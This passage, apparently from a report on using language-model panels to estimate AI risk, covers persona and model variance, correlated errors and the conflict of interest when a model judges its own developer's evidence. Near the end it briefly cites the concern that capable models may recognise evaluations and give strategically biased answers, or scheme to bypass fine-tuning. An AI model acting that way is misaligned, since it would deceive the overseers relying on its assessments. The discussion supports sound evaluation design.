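The researchers treat $550,000 as the intended reading, but the original wording gives some support to the models' reading. If nothing else in the risk model allowed for victims who refuse to pay, the humans' answers would make the estimated damage from ransoms more than three times too high. Either way, the gap came from the question, and averaging the answers would have taught nobody anything about ransomware.

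The second round made the Opus 4.1 panel's estimates worse. The only simulated expert that read the question as intended first estimated $575,000. After the mediator's summary gave a mean of $254,000 and mentioned one notably higher estimate, this expert cut its figure to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward". The equivalent expert on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and explained that the others had probably mixed the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. Simulated experts can give up a well-founded answer because it is unusual, even without social pressure from colleagues.

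### Five personas are close to one expert

The researchers used the ransomware questions to measure how much of the variation came from the personas and how much from the underlying model. The differences are in percentage points per task.

| What changes | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| The persona, on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The model, with the same persona | 4.8 | 4.4 |

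Changing the persona's job description in the prompt mattered half as much as changing the model, and hardly mattered after the mediator's summary. Adding more personas would therefore do little to reduce the panel's error. Under the formula for shared errors, five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent experts.

Close agreement also makes the panel look too certain. The spread of the simulated experts' answers only partly reflects how uncertain the estimates are, and the mediator's summary narrows that spread further. The researchers recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round answers and by the gap between different models. A panel that uses simulated experts should therefore add more models before it adds more personas.

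### Do different models make different mistakes?

Newer studies suggest that models from different developers still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two AI responses in 400 cases with a trusted answer. They measured how often the models made the same mistakes and used the shared-error formula to calculate how many independent judges each group of models was equivalent to.

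| Group of models | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five small open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models, whose weights anyone can download, doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, because they made different mistakes from the strong models. Yet the three strongest models had the most accurate majority vote. On 300 pairs from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed group was more accurate, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for the strongest three. To choose the best mixture, an organiser needs some questions with known answers as well as the correlations.

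*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation among forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual figure for people. Some correlation is unavoidable when the outcome is yes or no. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, both miss by 70 points although neither made a mistake. The comparison with people is therefore fair only if the human figure comes from similar questions.

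Voting can also discard a right answer that one model has found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The comparison slightly favours the best single model, because nobody could be sure which model was best before marking the answers. But the result still shows the danger of treating a lone answer as an error, as a panel might have done with Expert E's 0.

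The closest evidence on rubrics is *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared language models with another kind of automatic judge. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. They also tended to give lower scores than the human raters. This may be due to a tendency to avoid top grades or to disagreement among the human raters, and the study could not separate the two.

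### Jobs for a model

The best use of a model today seems to be testing the rubric before the human panel sees it. An organiser can run several models on old test reports, read their reasons and look for items that the models interpret differently. If somebody had done this with the ransom question, a few dollars' worth of answers would have revealed the ambiguity before nine experts spent weeks on the study. The organiser still needs a practice session with people, because models and humans don't always misread the same items.

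A model could also be a useful critic. A human critic might read 50 randomly chosen logs, while a model could read them all and list those in which a refusal seems to have been counted as a failure. A person can check each listed log in a minute or two, so a false alarm wastes little time. But the panel might mistake an empty list for proof that the logs are sound. To estimate how many faults the model misses, the organiser can plant a few known ones and count how many it finds.

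Summarising is risky because every expert reads the summary before scoring again. The mediator in the ransom example did not recommend a value, as instructed, but its mean and its remark about one high estimate were enough to shift the outlier's estimate. A safer summary would leave out the mean and give the outlier's reason, which in this case was that the question was about victims who pay. The facilitator can ask each expert to approve the sentence that summarises their reason.

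If a model acts as an extra scorer, the panel should keep its score sealed until the humans have submitted theirs, and should leave it out of their average. Suppose five copies of one model each add a 3 to the invented panel's first scores of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0. The mean rises from 2.4 to 2.7, and half the weight goes to what is nearly a single opinion. Reporting the model's score separately avoids this. A large gap between the human and model scores is a reason to compare their arguments, since one side may have misread the item.

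Replacing humans entirely with language models is defensible for rough estimates that nobody would otherwise make, such as those for the eight ransomware-style risk models that had no human panel. The evidence is too weak to justify doing so when the panel must judge whether a model is safe. Nobody has shown that a language model panel's risk estimates are right, and its two best-tested versions gave estimates of the number of attacks that differed 19-fold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that policymakers may distrust a language model's estimate even when it is as accurate as a human's, because human experts have an institutional standing that models lack. The paper favours combining model estimates with human oversight. Barrett and colleagues also expect a mixed panel of humans and language models to improve on their method.

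### When a model judges its own developer's evidence

If Claude scored the evidence for a new Claude model, Anthropic would have trained both the scorer and the model being scored. An outsider could not easily tell whether that training had made the scorer lenient. The panel would exclude an Anthropic employee from scoring, and it makes sense to exclude Anthropic's models too. The employee and the models could still answer factual questions about the tests.

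Shared errors are a problem even if the model is not lenient. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to make the same mistakes. Developers may use their models to write test questions or mark the answers. A related model on the panel could then miss a marking error for the same reason the original marker did.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* uses the term "epistemic circularity" for the general problem that the tool estimating the risk has the same kind of architecture as the system under assessment. It warns that more capable models may recognise when someone is evaluating an AI system and give strategically biased answers. In Barrett and colleagues' results, GPT-4o-mini rated seven of the eight defeaters as likely, but gave only 19 per cent to the remaining one, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning (further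 training of an already trained model). That low figure may be reasonable, and nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything, but a language model's opinion is especially weak evidence on whether language models deceive people.

Using another developer's model removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may not remove the shared errors. On Hossain and colleagues' main set, leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between the Gemini models. The earlier study's finding about developers may therefore not hold for the newest models or for this kind of task.

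An organiser can test whether a model is lenient towards its own developer by giving it the same reports twice, in separate sessions, with only the developer's name changed. If its scores average half a point higher under its own developer's name, it should not score that developer's evidence. A model that recognises its developer's tests from other details could still pass this check, so the reports should describe tests unfamiliar to the model.

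Confidential evidence limits the choice of model further. A developer will probably refuse to send its security logs to a rival's model. The panel could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, but the five small models Hossain and colleagues tested averaged only 66 per cent accuracy on their main set, where guessing would score 50. A larger open-weight model might do better, but the organiser should test it on old reports with known faults before using it on real ones.
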